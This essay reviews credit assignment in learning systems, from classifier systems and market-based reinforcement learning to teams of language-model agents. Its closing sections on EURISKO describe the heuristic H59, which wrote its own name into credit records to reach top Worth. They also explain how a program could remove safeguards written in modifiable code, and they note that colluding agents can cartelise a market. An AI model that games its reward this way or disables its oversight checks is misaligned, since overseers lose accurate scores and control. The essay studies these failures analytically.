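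In a classifier system, removing one rule can change every later action, so the only reliable way to measure that rule's effect is to rerun the episode without it. With 100 rules, this means up to 100 extra runs for each reward, and a robot in a real room cannot restart from exactly the same state.

### Counterfactual credit in teams of language models

Re-running is easier for a team of language-model agents, in which several copies of a model take different roles and exchange text. If the agents read only recorded text, a program can return to any point in the record, change one message and let the team continue from there. Researchers began using this method for credit assignment in 2025 and 2026.

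In *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration*, Li, Tian and colleagues (2026) trained pairs of agents: a Thinker, which writes out some reasoning, and a Solver, which gives the answer. When both receive the same reward, a Thinker that adds nothing is still rewarded whenever the Solver is right. Li and colleagues instead rewarded the Thinker with the pair's score minus the Solver's score without it. They couldn't do the same for the Solver, because without a Solver there is no answer to score.

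The gains were modest. On MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, four models improved their accuracy by 1 to 2.2 percentage points over the shared reward, or 5 to 11 more problems solved. With a different training algorithm, one model scored 84.4 percent with the new method and 87.0 percent with the shared reward. The comparison somewhat favors the new method, which used more computation for extra runs and marking.

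*Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) applies a similar idea to a planner that hands out subtasks to workers. It presents the Shapley formula but, to save computation, calculates only how the result changes when one worker is masked out. This is a difference reward and would give the fingers and lamp 100, 100 and 0. The system adds this credit to a team reward and a reward for valid tool calls. It averaged 32.56 on four benchmarks, compared with 30.81 for the best baseline without individual credit. Training raised the share of worker calls that helped from 11.0 to 13.0 percent and cut the share that hurt from 5.5 to 4.4 percent. More than four in five calls still made no difference by this measure, but some of them may have duplicated useful calls, since duplicates also score 0.

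Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Trace Is the State*, object to assigning credit by removing an agent's message, because the agents that would have read it then receive an input they would never normally see. They prove that this shifts the credit of every message the agent might have written by the same amount. The ranking of those messages is unaffected, but comparisons between agents become unreliable, and more runs don't fix this.

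Chen and colleagues' method, C3, replaces a message with others that the same agent might have written and has the team finish the task several times from each. It then credits each message by comparing its average result with the average for the rest. On a two-agent team, they checked these credits against an estimate that took more computation, based on 16 fresh runs per message. With only four runs per message, C3's ranking had a correlation of 0.69 with that estimate, while a model trained to predict a message's value without running the team from it had a correlation of 0.29. When they used the credits for training, accuracy on MATH500 reached 82.8 percent, compared with 74.5 percent when the whole team shared a single score.

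That result comes from a small model, limited to 512 tokens (word fragments) per answer, on problems with checkable answers. With longer answers, the gain over the untrained model was 2.3 points, compared with 1.2 for a method that predicts values, but each method had only one training run.

Credit was much harder to measure in longer chains. Chen and colleagues split the runs for each opening message in half and checked whether both halves ranked the alternatives in the same order. With 16 runs per decision, the correlation was 0.64 for two agents, 0.15 for five and 0.01 for ten, mainly because changing the first message in the ten-agent chain had almost no effect on the final result. More runs would reduce the noise, but they would still find very little credit to assign to that message.

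Re-running also takes more computation as the record gets longer and the number of messages grows, according to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026). *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) describes LLM-MCA, which takes less computation because a language model reads the conversation and judges each agent's contribution. This method does not guarantee factoredness, because it never measures what would have happened otherwise.

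### Rewards along the way

Designers often add small rewards for progress so that the parts don't have to wait for the final result. But these can change which behavior is best, as with the robot that earned a point for every step it spent next to its food. In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (1999), Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell found the condition under which added rewards leave the best policy unchanged. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and pays a bonus for each move from s to s′ of

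γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor. When the program adds up the discounted bonuses over an episode, each intermediate potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. If the final state has a potential of 0, the sum is −Φ(starting state), whatever the agent did in between.

If states with the bowl within reach have a potential of 10, all others have 0, and there is no discounting, the robot gains 10 points when it reaches the bowl and loses them when it leaves. It no longer earns points by parking there. Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that any other kind of bonus changes the best policy in at least one environment.

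Potentials could also correct the strong overgeneral rules that made ZCS fail. In the earlier two-state example, the right actions earned 1,000 and 200 points, and the rule "either state → A" averaged 500. If each state's potential equals the reward for its best action, both right actions earn 0 after shaping. "Either state → A" earns 0 in state 1 and −200 in state 2, so it averages −100 and ranks below "state 2 → B". But the designer would need to know the best reward in every state beforehand, which is much of what the program is supposed to learn.

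With several learners, potential-based shaping doesn't change the Nash equilibria, the points at which no learner can gain by changing its behavior alone. In *Potential-Based Difference Rewards for Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, Devlin, Yliniemi and colleagues combine this shaping with difference rewards, and note that shaping requires knowledge of the specific task. Shaping also preserves any flaws in the original reward, because the best policy is still the one that is best according to that reward.

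### When the payments have to add up

A program can award 200 points for a 100-point increase because the points are only stored numbers, but a business partnership cannot distribute more than it earns. The economist Bengt Holmström showed in *Moral Hazard in Teams* (1982) when such a limit rules out correct incentives. In his model, each member chooses how much effort to make, nobody else can observe that choice, and the effort burdens only that member. The members always divide the whole output among themselves. Holmström proved that no way of dividing it makes the efficient level of effort an equilibrium.

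The argument is short if the shares change smoothly with output. At the efficient level of effort, the last bit of effort costs a member as much as it adds to output. A member will work that hard only if they receive the full value of each extra unit of output. A partnership of two would therefore have to pay out two units for every extra unit it produced.

For example, suppose each unit of effort adds 10 to output, and an effort of e reduces the member's own payoff by e²/2. The efficient effort is 10 each, which gives an output of 200, a total reduction of 100, and a net gain of 100. If the two members split the output equally, each gets only 5 from an additional unit of effort, so both stop at an effort of 5. Output falls to 100, the total reduction to 25, and the net gain to 75.

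Holmström's remedy was to bring in an outsider who can absorb a surplus or a shortfall. The outsider could pay each of the two members the entire output and charge each a fixed fee of 100. If output is 200, each member nets 100 and the budget balances. If output is 180, each member nets 80 and the outsider keeps the remaining 20.

The theorem assumes that each agent's effort reduces its own payoff. A rule in a classifier system has no effort to save, so the designer can give each finger rule a fixed half of the system-level reward. These rewards are factored and add up to 100, although they are as noisy as the team reward. The conflict returns if the program deducts points from both the part and the system for the computing time the part uses. If a calculation earns the system 15 points but uses 10 points of computing time, a part with a half share gains 7.5 points and loses 10. The part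 scores higher if it skips the calculation, but the system then misses a net gain of 5 points.

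## Can a market make self-interested rules serve the whole system?

Holland's classifier system already resembles a market, since its rules bid for the right to act and pass credit to one another, but it still lets free riders gain strength. Several researchers have tried to fix this by restricting how credit can enter the system or change hands, so that a part can gain credit only by improving the whole program's performance. The parts are "self-interested" only in the sense that the program keeps and copies those whose credit, a stored number, grows.

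### Credit from nowhere

In the bucket brigade, one rule's payment is another rule's income. But Holland's system has no law of credit conservation, as Kwee, Hutter and Schmidhuber (2001) point out in *Market-Based Reinforcement Learning in Partially Observable Worlds*. The program removes bankrupt rules and gives their replacements starting strength that did not come from any other rule.

The starting strength given to new rules can support a useless rule indefinitely. Suppose rule F posts a message that never leads to a reward, but new rules keep appearing that respond to it. Each newcomer starts with a strength of 100, pays F a tenth of its current strength whenever it acts, and is removed once it falls below 50. This takes seven turns, during which F receives 52 points. The program then adds a new rule with another 100 points. F therefore earns about 7.5 points per turn, enough to hold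 its strength near 75 without any reward from the environment. F also pays its own bids to the rules that lead to it, so they survive too.

New strength can also cause inflation if it enters faster than taxes and bids remove it. Bids then rise while the reward stays the same. A rule that collects a reward of 100 points gains 90 when a typical bid is 10, but loses 900 when a typical bid is 1,000. At that level, the reward has little influence on which rules survive.

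The remedy is credit conservation, which means that credit enters the system only as external reward and can otherwise only be transferred or spent. According to Kwee and colleagues, the first systems to enforce this were Schmidhuber's 1987 PSALMs ("prototypical self-referential associating learning mechanisms"). Their parts, called agents, bid for the right to carry out actions. Some actions build, connect or modify other agents, and some transfer credit, so the system can also learn how to assign credit.

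Conserving money fixes the total but not who holds it. In PSALM3, the third version, agents could take money from other agents and use it for a while in ways that did nothing for the system. If a useful agent has 300 points and a useless one has 10, the useless agent can take 200 and outbid the useful one by 210 to 100. The total is still 310, so checking it would not reveal the problem.

Schmidhuber's neural bucket brigade of 1989 applied conservation to a neural network, using connection weights as money. The units form small groups, and in each group only the unit with the largest input becomes active. When an active unit helps activate a unit on the next step, the connection between them loses a fraction of its weight, 0.5 percent in the experiments. The program divides this amount among the connections that had just activated the first unit, in proportion to their contributions. If two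 connections contributed 0.6 and 0.4, they receive 0.003 and 0.002 of an amount of 0.005. Weight enters the network only as reward and leaves only through the input units, which have no incoming connections to receive it.

Schmidhuber tested the network on XOR, in which the right answer is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network found a solution after about 155 presentations of each of the four input patterns, but most of the 20 solutions were brittle, and as few as five more training cycles could make performance worse. Finding a solution that lasted through 100 further presentations took about 674 presentations per pattern. With two hidden units instead of three, the network still found solutions, but none were stable. Conserving credit was therefore not enough to keep the network at a good solution, even on a task with four input patterns.

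### Selling the whole situation

Eric Baum's Hayek machine, named after the economist Friedrich Hayek, adds property rights to conservation. At any moment one agent owns the "world", meaning the whole current situation of the task, and only that agent may act on it. Baum and Durdanovic (2000), in *Evolution of Cooperative Problem Solving in an Artificial Economy*, describe a version in which each agent is a short program with a stored wealth. The system repeats four steps:

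1. Each agent runs its program on a copy of the current situation and estimates the value of the result. It bids this estimate or its entire wealth, whichever is smaller.
2. The highest bidder pays its bid to the current owner and becomes the new owner.
3. The new owner acts, often making several moves, and keeps any reward that arrives.
4. The system holds another auction, and the owner receives the winning bid.

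The current owner can also bid. If it wins it pays itself, so it can refuse any offer it considers too low.

Suppose agent A buys the world for 60 points because its closest rival bid 59. A then makes the situation worse, and the next buyer offers only 40. A has lost 20 points. If a reward of 5 had arrived while A was the owner, it would still have lost 15. In general,

change in wealth = reward received as owner + selling price − purchase price

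To buy the world, an agent must outbid every rival, so it profits only if it gets more out of the situation than any rival was willing to pay. If the rivals' bids are accurate, its profit is close to the difference it makes to the system. That profit is close to a difference reward, but Hayek gets it from the other agents' bids without recalculating anything.

A free rider like the lamp rule cannot profit here. If it buys the world for 95 points and flashes the lamp, the world is worth no more than before, so the rule can resell it for 95 at most. Hayek also taxes each agent for the instructions it executes, which leaves the lamp agent with a small loss. Because the agents act in sequence, each can receive the full value of its improvement without the system paying out more than it earns. This is impossible for Holmström's partners, who divide a joint output.

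Baum and Durdanovic's results include a real example. Rush Hour is a puzzle in which the player slides cars around a crowded grid until a marked car can leave. Four agents solved puzzle 20 for a reward of 13 points. Before taxes and payments to the agents that created them, their accounts were:

| Agent | Paid | Received | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1052 | 6.749 | 7.369 | +0.620 |
| A1011 | 7.369 | 9.208 | +1.839 |
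| A1006 | 9.208 | 13.741 | +4.533 |
| A1198 | 13.741 | 13 (the reward) | −0.741 |

A1198 won two auctions in a row and made its second payment to itself. The changes add up to 6.251, the reward minus the first purchase price. A1198 slightly overestimated the situation and lost money, though it made a profit on other puzzles.

An agent in this economy creates a mutated copy of itself when its wealth exceeds ten times the standard starting amount. It pays the copy's starting wealth out of its own, so no new money enters the economy, and then receives about a tenth of the copy's profits. The system removes an agent when its wealth falls below its starting amount and returns what is left to the agent's creator.

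Owning the whole world makes an agent answerable for its effects only if the next buyer can judge them. If A damages the situation and the next agent's program fails to detect it, that agent may pay 80 for something worth 40. A then gains 20 points for doing harm, and the buyer loses 40. Buyers that keep making this mistake go broke, but A keeps profiting as long as new ones replace them. Ownership also doesn't help if the reward itself is wrong. The robot that earned a point for every step next to its food would buy the world, stay beside the food, and outbid any agent that wanted to eat it.

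An agent can also go broke while doing something useful. Baum's first version, Hayek1, used simple rules like those of a classifier system. Baum and Durdanovic explain that in such a system, a sequence of agents is stable only if each is followed, on average, by one with a higher bid. A human programmer, however, would naturally give urgent rules high bids. For example, an agent that steers away from a cliff might bid 90 so that it always gets its turn, while the ordinary driving agent that acts next bids 50. The cliff agent then loses 40 points every time it saves the robot. Partly for this reason, Hayek1 solved large problems only when it received extra rewards for partial progress. In the later version, Hayek3, agents calculate their bids from the situation, so bids can rise as a solution gets closer.

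### Stacks of blocks and scrambled cubes

Baum and Durdanovic's main test was a version of Blocks World, a standard problem in artificial intelligence. The program must copy the first of four stacks of colored blocks by moving blocks only among the other three, then signal that it has finished. The reward equals the height of the stack, or zero if the copy is wrong or takes too many moves. Training began with one block and moved on to taller stacks as performance improved.

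Hayek3 solved problems with 100-block stacks almost every time, and its best run solved nearly 90 percent of those with 200 blocks. Hundreds of agents acted in turn, although the reward came only at the end. The best competing method, a neural network trained by temporal-difference learning, reached only eight blocks, even on an easier version in which the experimenters signaled when the copy was finished.

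Both systems used NumCorrect, a hand-written function that counts how many blocks at the bottom of the copy are already right. Without it, Hayek3 managed about 50 blocks and the neural network managed four. In other runs, Baum and Durdanovic added an instruction that picks one of two expressions at random, and Hayek3 then discovered the exact formula for NumCorrect. But the formula took so long to compute that, after a week, the system could reliably solve only 20-block problems. The economy therefore outperforms the other methods even without the hand-written NumCorrect, but it needed that function to reach 200 blocks.

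The trained population divided the work among three kinds of agent. A few "cleaners" removed wrong blocks from the copy. About a thousand "stackers" each tried a different way of adding blocks, and a few "closers" declared the copy finished. A stacker's bid rose with the number of correct blocks its moves would produce, so the auction selected the stacker that made the most progress. The method failed when the next block lay so deep in another stack that no agent could reach it.

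Hayek learned to restore about half of a scrambled Rubik's cube and then stopped improving. In one run it solved 80 percent of cubes scrambled with 20 quarter-turns and 40 percent of those scrambled with 30. In another, it restored the first layer and two more pieces. Further progress required long sequences of moves that leave the finished part intact, and mutation was unlikely to produce such a sequence. Hayek solved 15 of the 40 Rush Hour puzzles across all runs, and at most nine in a single run. Genetic programming, which breeds whole programs, never solved any of the original puzzles.

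Some runs included agents whose only job was to create other agents and share in their profits. These runs did 30 to 50 percent better than a control that used randomly mutated agents instead of designed ones. However, the creators used so much computing time that the system did no better overall than the simpler version.

### Removing one principle at a time

Baum and Durdanovic also broke each principle on purpose. When new agents received money from outside the system, or when a bug created money, the agents soon exploited the new source and stopped cooperating on the task. The normal tax was a millionth of a point per instruction. When taxes removed money too quickly, only more or less random agents remained.

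To break property rights, they picked the winner of each auction at random, with probability proportional to its bid, as in ZCS. An owner can then no longer refuse a bad offer. If it bids 60 to keep the world and another agent bids 20, the other agent wins a quarter of the time, and the owner must then sell the world for 20 points despite valuing it at 60. These runs never solved problems with more than six blocks, even with NumCorrect, and made no progress on Rubik's cube.

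That is far below 200 blocks, but the change did more than weaken property rights. With a thousand stackers, a random draw rarely picks the one with the best move, so performance would fall even if every agent's wealth were accurate. The runs with created money are clearer evidence that agents will take unearned credit when they can, although Baum and Durdanovic describe that collapse without giving scores.

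Kwee and colleagues had much less success when they rebuilt a Hayek machine. They worked from Hayek4, a version with a different programming language, for which Baum and Durdanovic had reported a general solution to Blocks World. They limited each agent to one rule instead of the several allowed in the original, fixed the reward at 100 points regardless of stack height, and added a temporal-difference update to adjust the bids. So their experiment is not an exact replication, and it didn't test the system that reached 200 blocks.

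Kwee and colleagues first installed five agents known to form a general solution. Stacks grew to 20 blocks within 800 problems and to 30 within 1,000. They then let agents create copies, with mutation still off, and progress became much slower. They suspected that the new agents were disrupting the solution, because each one bids just above the current highest bid and so always wins its first auction. When the system had to find a solution from scratch, it typically got no further than stacks of five blocks. They concluded that "making Hayek stable still seems to remain an art".

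In their experiment, the payments could support a good team of agents once it existed, but the system failed to find one. Baum and Durdanovic also noted in their original results that new agents often caused failures, and they calculated their main score only from problems in which no new agent took part.

Kwee and colleagues' version solved a small maze based on Woods101, the maze with two places that look alike. With one digit of memory, it learned a solution after about 1,000 attempts. The population rose above 1,000 agents and then shrank to eight, one of which was unnecessary.

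### Second prices and duplicate agents

None of this proved that agents which pursue their own profit will learn the best behavior for the system. Chang, Kaushik and colleagues (2020), in *Decentralized Reinforcement Learning*, looked for auction rules that would allow such a proof. They began with Baum's observation that if each agent bids the total reward the system can expect when that agent acts now and the best agents act from then on, the highest bidder is always the agent that should act. The remaining problem is to make this honest bid the most profitable one.

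In Hayek's auction the winner pays its own bid, so an agent that could earn 80 points does best to bid just above its closest rival, perhaps 61 against 60. The previous owner then receives 61 for a situation worth 80, and agents further back in the sequence receive even less.

Chang and colleagues used a Vickrey auction, in which the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. The agent can now bid its true value of 80 and still pay 60. A lower bid wouldn't reduce the price, and if it fell below 60, the agent would lose a profitable purchase. A bid above 80 changes the outcome only if a rival also bids more than 80, and then the agent pays more than the situation is worth.

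But this rule creates a problem when one auction follows another. For honest bidding to be best for the system, the previous owner has to receive the full value of the situation, which is the highest bid. If the bids are 100 and 60, the seller receives 100 while the buyer pays 60, so the system adds 40 points that no one paid. Agents can then bid far too much at no cost, which Chang and colleagues call a market bubble. Paying the seller only 60 would conserve credit but undervalue its work.

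Their solution is to create at least two agents for every possible action. The copies value each situation equally, so if all bid honestly, the two highest bids are the same. The buyer then pays what the seller receives. Their main theorem is that honest bidding is then a Nash equilibrium and the winner pays exactly what it bid. The system then behaves optimally.

The theorem shows that a good equilibrium exists, but not that agents will find it. For example, suppose there are no duplicate agents, and one agent values a situation at 1 point and bids 100, while another values it at 2 and bids 0. The first agent wins, pays nothing and gains 1 point. The second would have to pay 100 for something worth 2, so it stays out. Neither has a reason to change its bid, so the wrong agent acts every time. Adding a copy of the second agent would help, because the two copies would compete and tend to raise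 their bids toward 2.

When duplicate agents bid honestly, the winner also makes no profit, because it pays the full value of what it buys. A system like Hayek, which breeds from agents that grow rich, would then have no profits to select on. Chang and colleagues kept the set of agents fixed and trained only their bids.

In their experiments, the copies sampled their bids at random, so the two highest bids weren't exactly equal, and the designers still had to decide how much the seller should get. They compared the options on a row of six positions with a reward of 0.8 at the far end. When the seller received the highest bid and the buyer paid the second-highest, a bubble formed even with duplicates. The agent that moved left outbid the one that moved right, so the system could shuttle back and forth without reaching the reward. The system learned fastest when the seller received the second-highest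 bid and each agent had a duplicate. No version without duplicates found the best behavior.

The same version also learned to rotate and shift distorted images of handwritten digits until a separate program could recognize them, with an average score of 0.933 out of 1. On a task with two rooms, it adapted to a change of goal faster than a single learner that chose among the same pre-trained skills. The designers supplied the actions in both tasks, so these results provide little evidence about whether a market can produce useful new agents, which is where Kwee and colleagues got stuck.

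### Owning part of the world

Selling the whole world to one agent means only one agent can act at a time. The robot arm with two fingers would need a single agent that closes both. Each bidder also has to value the whole situation, including parts it will never act on.

*Market-based Architectures in RL and Beyond* (Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh, 2025) calls this arrangement a "deep market" and proposes a "wide market" as an alternative. In a wide market, the program divides the situation into goods, such as quantities of iron ore, and agents buy only the goods they need. Many agents can then work at the same time, each on the goods it owns.

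The proposal has two difficulties. Finding prices at which supply matches demand for many goods is often computationally intractable. It is also unclear how to divide a situation that the agents can only partly observe. If two agents each buy half of a camera's view of a storeroom, a box hidden behind a shelf appears in neither half, so an agent could crush it without lowering the price of anything it owns. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh set both problems aside by assuming an algorithm that finds the prices and allocates the goods.

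They also suggest charging the owner in the deep market a small rent at every step, set as a fraction of its wealth. This would discourage an owner from holding on to the world indefinitely, which it could otherwise do at no cost because it pays itself when it outbids the others.

### Markets of language-model agents

Qi, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Economy of Minds*, rebuilt the Hayek machine with language models. All the agents use the same model, whose weights don't change, and differ only in their instructions. Each agent has one instruction for when to bid and another for what to do if it wins. The winner pays the previous winner and keeps any reward. Every agent pays rent at intervals, and the program removes those that run out of money. It creates new agents by prompting the model to vary the instructions of a rich agent or to correct those of a failed one.

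Each new agent bids slightly more than the highest competing bid in the first auction it can enter, and keeps that bid from then on. Qi and colleagues got worse results when they let the language model choose the bids, gave every agent the same bid, or used Holland's method of bidding a fraction of wealth.

They prove that, in a situation that keeps recurring, the highest surviving bid ends up close to the value of the best possible agent. Agents that bid too much go broke, and slightly higher bidders replace those that bid too little. But the proof assumes that payoffs don't drift and that, whenever bids are too low, there is some chance that a nearly optimal agent will appear. The second assumption requires that the search for better agents can succeed, and that search stalled in Kwee and colleagues' experiment.

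Credit conservation is looser here than in Hayek because new agents start with some wealth that the published procedure doesn't deduct from a parent. To limit the damage, the program removes any agent that goes bankrupt during a task, resets the others' wealth to what it was before the task, and runs the task again. The survivors lose what the bankrupt agent paid them in that attempt but keep what it paid them in earlier tasks.

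| Task | Economy of Minds | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| MATH, competition problems (Llama-3.1-8B) | 43.9% on average, 57.0% in the best run | 51.9%, one unrestricted agent |
| Questions about company filings | 52.5% on average, 65.0% at best | 45.0%, one unrestricted agent |
| Open-ended science questions | 8.5% on average, 20.0% at best | 1.8% on average, 5.0% at best, a self-improving agent system |
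| Chip design (energy × delay, lower is better) | 39.3 | 43.1, one unrestricted agent |
| Cost of moving data between cloud providers | 673 on average, 657 at best | 930, an evolutionary coding agent |

The agents in the market were restricted, for example to very short answers or a single tool, so even matching an unrestricted agent would be interesting. But on the mathematics problems, the headline figure of 57.0 percent comes from the best run, and the average run did worse than a single agent. The company-filings and science tests have only 20 questions each, so one question accounts for five percentage points.

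Qi and colleagues also tested the system on the company-filings task with parts removed. Without the auction, the average score fell from 52.5 to 48.0 percent, a difference of less than one question. The average fell to 33.5 percent when the program stopped copying rich agents and to 26.0 percent when it stopped correcting failed ones. On this task, rewriting the agents' instructions seems to have mattered much more than using an auction to choose which agent acts.

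They also checked whether the most capable agent would take over. An added agent with access to every tool multiplied briefly, then shrank back to a single copy while the specialists kept spreading. Collusion is harder to rule out. Qi and colleagues prove that an agent which always pays more than it gets back will eventually go broke, but payments within a group of agents cancel out. Suppose agent X buys a situation for 50 points, its partner Y buys it from X for 500 and collects a reward of 55, and X secretly returns most of the money. The pair gains 5 points. An outsider that could have earned 80 from the same situation never gets the chance, because it would have to bid more than 500. Qi and colleagues acknowledge that a cartel which doesn't lose money overall can survive and even become a monopoly.

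The poor results when the language model chose the bids fit other evidence. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (Struski, Swistak and colleagues, 2026) repeated classic economics experiments with language models in place of people. The models traded in a double auction, where both buyers and sellers make offers. Prices approached equilibrium more slowly than in human markets, or not at all, and the markets distributed goods less efficiently. Proving that honest bidding is the best strategy helps little if the bidders don't find that strategy.

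Markets of small models can still save money. *Decentralized LLM Workflows via Sequential Auctions* (2026) describes a market whose agents all use Gemini-3.5-flash-lite, an inexpensive model. On one task, a stronger model, Gemini-3.1-pro-preview, was more accurate than a single agent using the inexpensive model, and the market achieved 82 percent of that gain. The market's agents cost 0.054 cents per task, about a twentieth of the stronger model's cost. The market also needed an assessor to judge the work, which cost nearly as much as the agents and raised the total to 0.102 cents.

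## What happens when a program can rewrite the record of its own worth?

The rules in Holland's classifier systems could gain strength they had not earned, but they could not edit their strength values directly. EURISKO, a program that Douglas Lenat began at Stanford University in 1976, had no such barrier. Its rules could read and alter one another, the code that ran them, and the records of which rule had made each discovery.

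### Units, slots and Worth

EURISKO stored each piece of knowledge as a unit, a named record divided into slots. *EURISKO* (Lenat, 1983) includes the unit for the energy gun, a weapon from a war game about spaceships. Its IsA slot lists the categories the gun belongs to, and its MyCreator slot names the person who typed in the unit or the rule that created it. The Worth slot records how useful energy guns are on a ship, on a scale from 0 to 1,000, and the MyWorth slot records how useful the unit has been to the program. Both started at 500. Worth fell to 100 after simulated battles showed that a ship could carry enough armor to make energy guns harmless. MyWorth fell to 400 because the program had spent time on analogies with other weapons and found little.

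Heuristics, or rules of thumb, were units too. Each had several If slots for its conditions and several Then slots for its actions, and each slot held a few lines of Lisp code. The program kept lists of tasks, rated each task, and looked for heuristics relevant to the task at the top. Other things being equal, it gave priority to heuristics that were specific, fast and high in Worth.

Heuristics in EURISKO had the same format as everything else, so they could work on each other. In one run, a heuristic proposed generalizing H12, which had often succeeded. Another heuristic then replaced the AND that joined H12's conditions with OR. The new version passed a quick first test of relevance much more often but passed the stricter second test no more often. EURISKO deleted it and wrote several new heuristics, each of which would have prevented the mistake. One of them, which ruled out replacing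 AND with OR in an If slot, became a permanent entry.

Lenat's earlier program AM had rediscovered arithmetic and prime numbers by altering short pieces of Lisp, and he expected the same method to produce new heuristics. But the If and Then parts of many heuristics ran to more than a page of code, and at first the alterations almost always ruined them. He gradually divided the code among more kinds of slot, until the average piece shrank from 60 lines to three. After that, a high percentage of the changes produced useful heuristics.

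EURISKO's best-known success was in Traveller, the spaceship game. Players spent an imaginary trillion credits on a fleet, and most entrants in the 1981 national tournament built about 20 large ships. EURISKO's fleet had 96, most of them slow and heavily armored, and it won. After the organizers changed the rules, a different EURISKO fleet won in 1982. Some designs relied on loopholes in the rules. For instance, a hit on the crew reduced it to the next lower power of ten, so the program designed ships that needed 99 people and put 101 aboard. The first hit left 100, which was still enough to run the ship. Such loopholes suited Lenat, who wanted to win the game, but the one that the heuristic H59 exploited in EURISKO's own scoring did not.

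### How H59 reached a Worth of 999

H59 was one of the first heuristics that EURISKO produced, and it soon had a Worth of 999. Lenat recalls that this caused excitement and that nobody could see at first what made H59 so good. Close monitoring showed that whenever a new conjecture with a high Worth appeared, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers.

Lenat doesn't give the formula for raising the Worth of a conjecture's discoverers, but an invented one shows how effective H59's method could be. Suppose all heuristics start at 500, and each valuable conjecture moves every listed discoverer a tenth of the way from its present Worth to 1,000. A heuristic that contributes to one valuable conjecture in twenty gets credit for three of the first 60 and reaches 636. H59 gets credit for all 60 and reaches 999. H59 could get credit for a discovery it had played no part in, whereas the lamp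 rule had to act at the moment of reward.

H59 wrote its own name into credit records for work it had not done, which differed only slightly from what heuristics normally did. In a log that Lenat (1981) saved on March 20 of that year, the heuristic H1 put tasks on the program's list, and its code labeled each of them "CreditTo H1". H1 also set the Worth of every conjecture it made, using a formula that included its own Worth.

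The log also shows that the program's ordinary variation reached these parts of the code. In one step, the program took H1's code and replaced the name H1 with that of a new variant. In another, it copied a unit and lowered the copy's Worth from 300 to 26. The same kind of operation could write to any Worth slot.

A high Worth also protected a heuristic from deletion. One heuristic in the log deletes a creator of new units if its results have led nowhere and its Worth is 175 or less. H59 had a Worth of 999, so it would have escaped this rule however useless it was.

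Lenat found this kind of manipulation particularly hard to prevent, because heuristics with full access to the program's code would also have access to any safeguard in it. Suppose he had added a check that compared each list of discoverers with a record of the heuristics that had actually run. The check would also be Lisp code, which some change to the program could remove. A heuristic that made this change and then listed itself as the discoverer of other heuristics' finds would get a high Worth, so the program would keep and copy it. A second check to guard the first would have the same weakness. Such a safeguard might last a long time if few changes happened to affect it, but the scoring would favor any change that disabled it.

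EURISKO also damaged more than its scores. While working on Lisp itself, it formed the concept of atoms, the language's indivisible symbols, and then wrecked the environment it was running in by overwriting data attached to them. Lenat writes that this, too, was hard to prevent once the program could do it.

His solution to the H59 problem was a small "meta-level" of code that the rest of the program could not modify. He doesn't say what this layer contained or whether another heuristic later found a way around it. If it included the control code, he gave up little by protecting it. He had made that code modifiable so the program could improve it, but every attempt had ended in bugs.

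Lenat describes another heuristic as an even stranger bug. It appeared during an experiment he calls ill-advised, and its rule was to delete all machine-made heuristics because they were terrible. It was machine-made itself, and by luck EURISKO deleted it among the first. If a program deletes 20 machine-made heuristics in random order and stops when the one that triggers the deletions is gone, it loses an average of 9.5 of the other 19. Protecting the Worth scores would not have helped, because this heuristic could cause deletions without changing any score. A backup that heuristics could not erase would have limited the loss.

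### How reliable is the account?

The story of H59 depends on Lenat's own account. His paper describes it in one paragraph, without the heuristic's code, the date of the run, or the number of conjectures it added its name to. *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* (Johnson, 1984) gives a slightly different version, in which the heuristic searched the pool of new concepts for those with the highest Worth and inserted its name in their MyCreator slots. Johnson was a journalist who had interviewed Lenat, so his article is not independent confirmation.

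Lenat also took part in the selection. Each morning he went through the night's results, removed heuristics he thought invalid, and rewarded those he understood and liked. He gave himself 60 percent of the credit for the Traveller victory and the program 40 percent. The paper therefore can't show how the heuristics would have developed if Worth alone had determined which survived. However, H59's rise doesn't seem to have come from his approval, since by his account nobody understood the heuristic until its score was already high.

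Lenat's earlier program, AM, had also drawn criticism. Graeme Ritchie and Keith Hanna argued in *AM: A Case Study in AI Methodology* (1984) that the published description of AM did not match what the program actually did, which made its achievements hard to judge. Lenat and John Seely Brown replied the same year in *Why AM and EURISKO Appear to Work*, attributing much of AM's success to the close relationship between Lisp and mathematics. Lenat had already conceded this in the EURISKO paper, writing that in this light AM's success looked "much more like a fluke". *Some Documents on Am and Eurisko* traces some of the criticism to misunderstandings caused by the informal pseudocode Lenat used to describe AM in his thesis.

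For decades, outsiders could not settle such questions by reading EURISKO's code. Lenat had not shared it, and he later said he had kept no copy. In November 2023, a programmer found Lenat's old files in SAILDART, a public archive of Stanford computer files. White_Flame's *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO* reports that a password had locked the files until Lenat's death. Another programmer then ran EURISKO on a modern version of its original Lisp system with almost no changes, and seveno4's *EURISKO* gives instructions for doing so. Stanford's library also holds a December 1975 printout of AM's code, Lenat's *AM coding in Interlisp*.

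The recovered material confirms much of the design, with logs that contain Worth numbers, credit labels, and heuristics that alter other heuristics. A second log, from March 29 (Lenat, 1981), lists a heuristic called HAvoid2AND. The name fits the lesson about AND and OR, but it is weak evidence of what the heuristic did. The same log shows the program destroying new units because it could not distinguish them from old ones, a problem Lenat's paper also describes.

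Neither White_Flame nor seveno4 reports finding H59 or reproducing its rise. The name is also slightly puzzling, because it looks like one from the handwritten series. In the logs, the program names a new heuristic after its parent, as in H1-1, while H61, H62 and H63 were heuristics that people added by hand. Lenat may have renamed H59 or changed the naming convention. The logs make his story easy to believe because they show all the operations that a heuristic like H59 would need, but they provide no estimate of how often such heuristics appear.

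### Would a planning agent tamper on purpose?

EURISKO tried H59, recorded its Worth, and kept it because it scored well, without having predicted the high score. A planning agent instead predicts the results of its possible actions and takes the one with the highest predicted value. If one of those actions would change how the agent scores results, its choice depends on whether it evaluates the future with the old scoring or the new.

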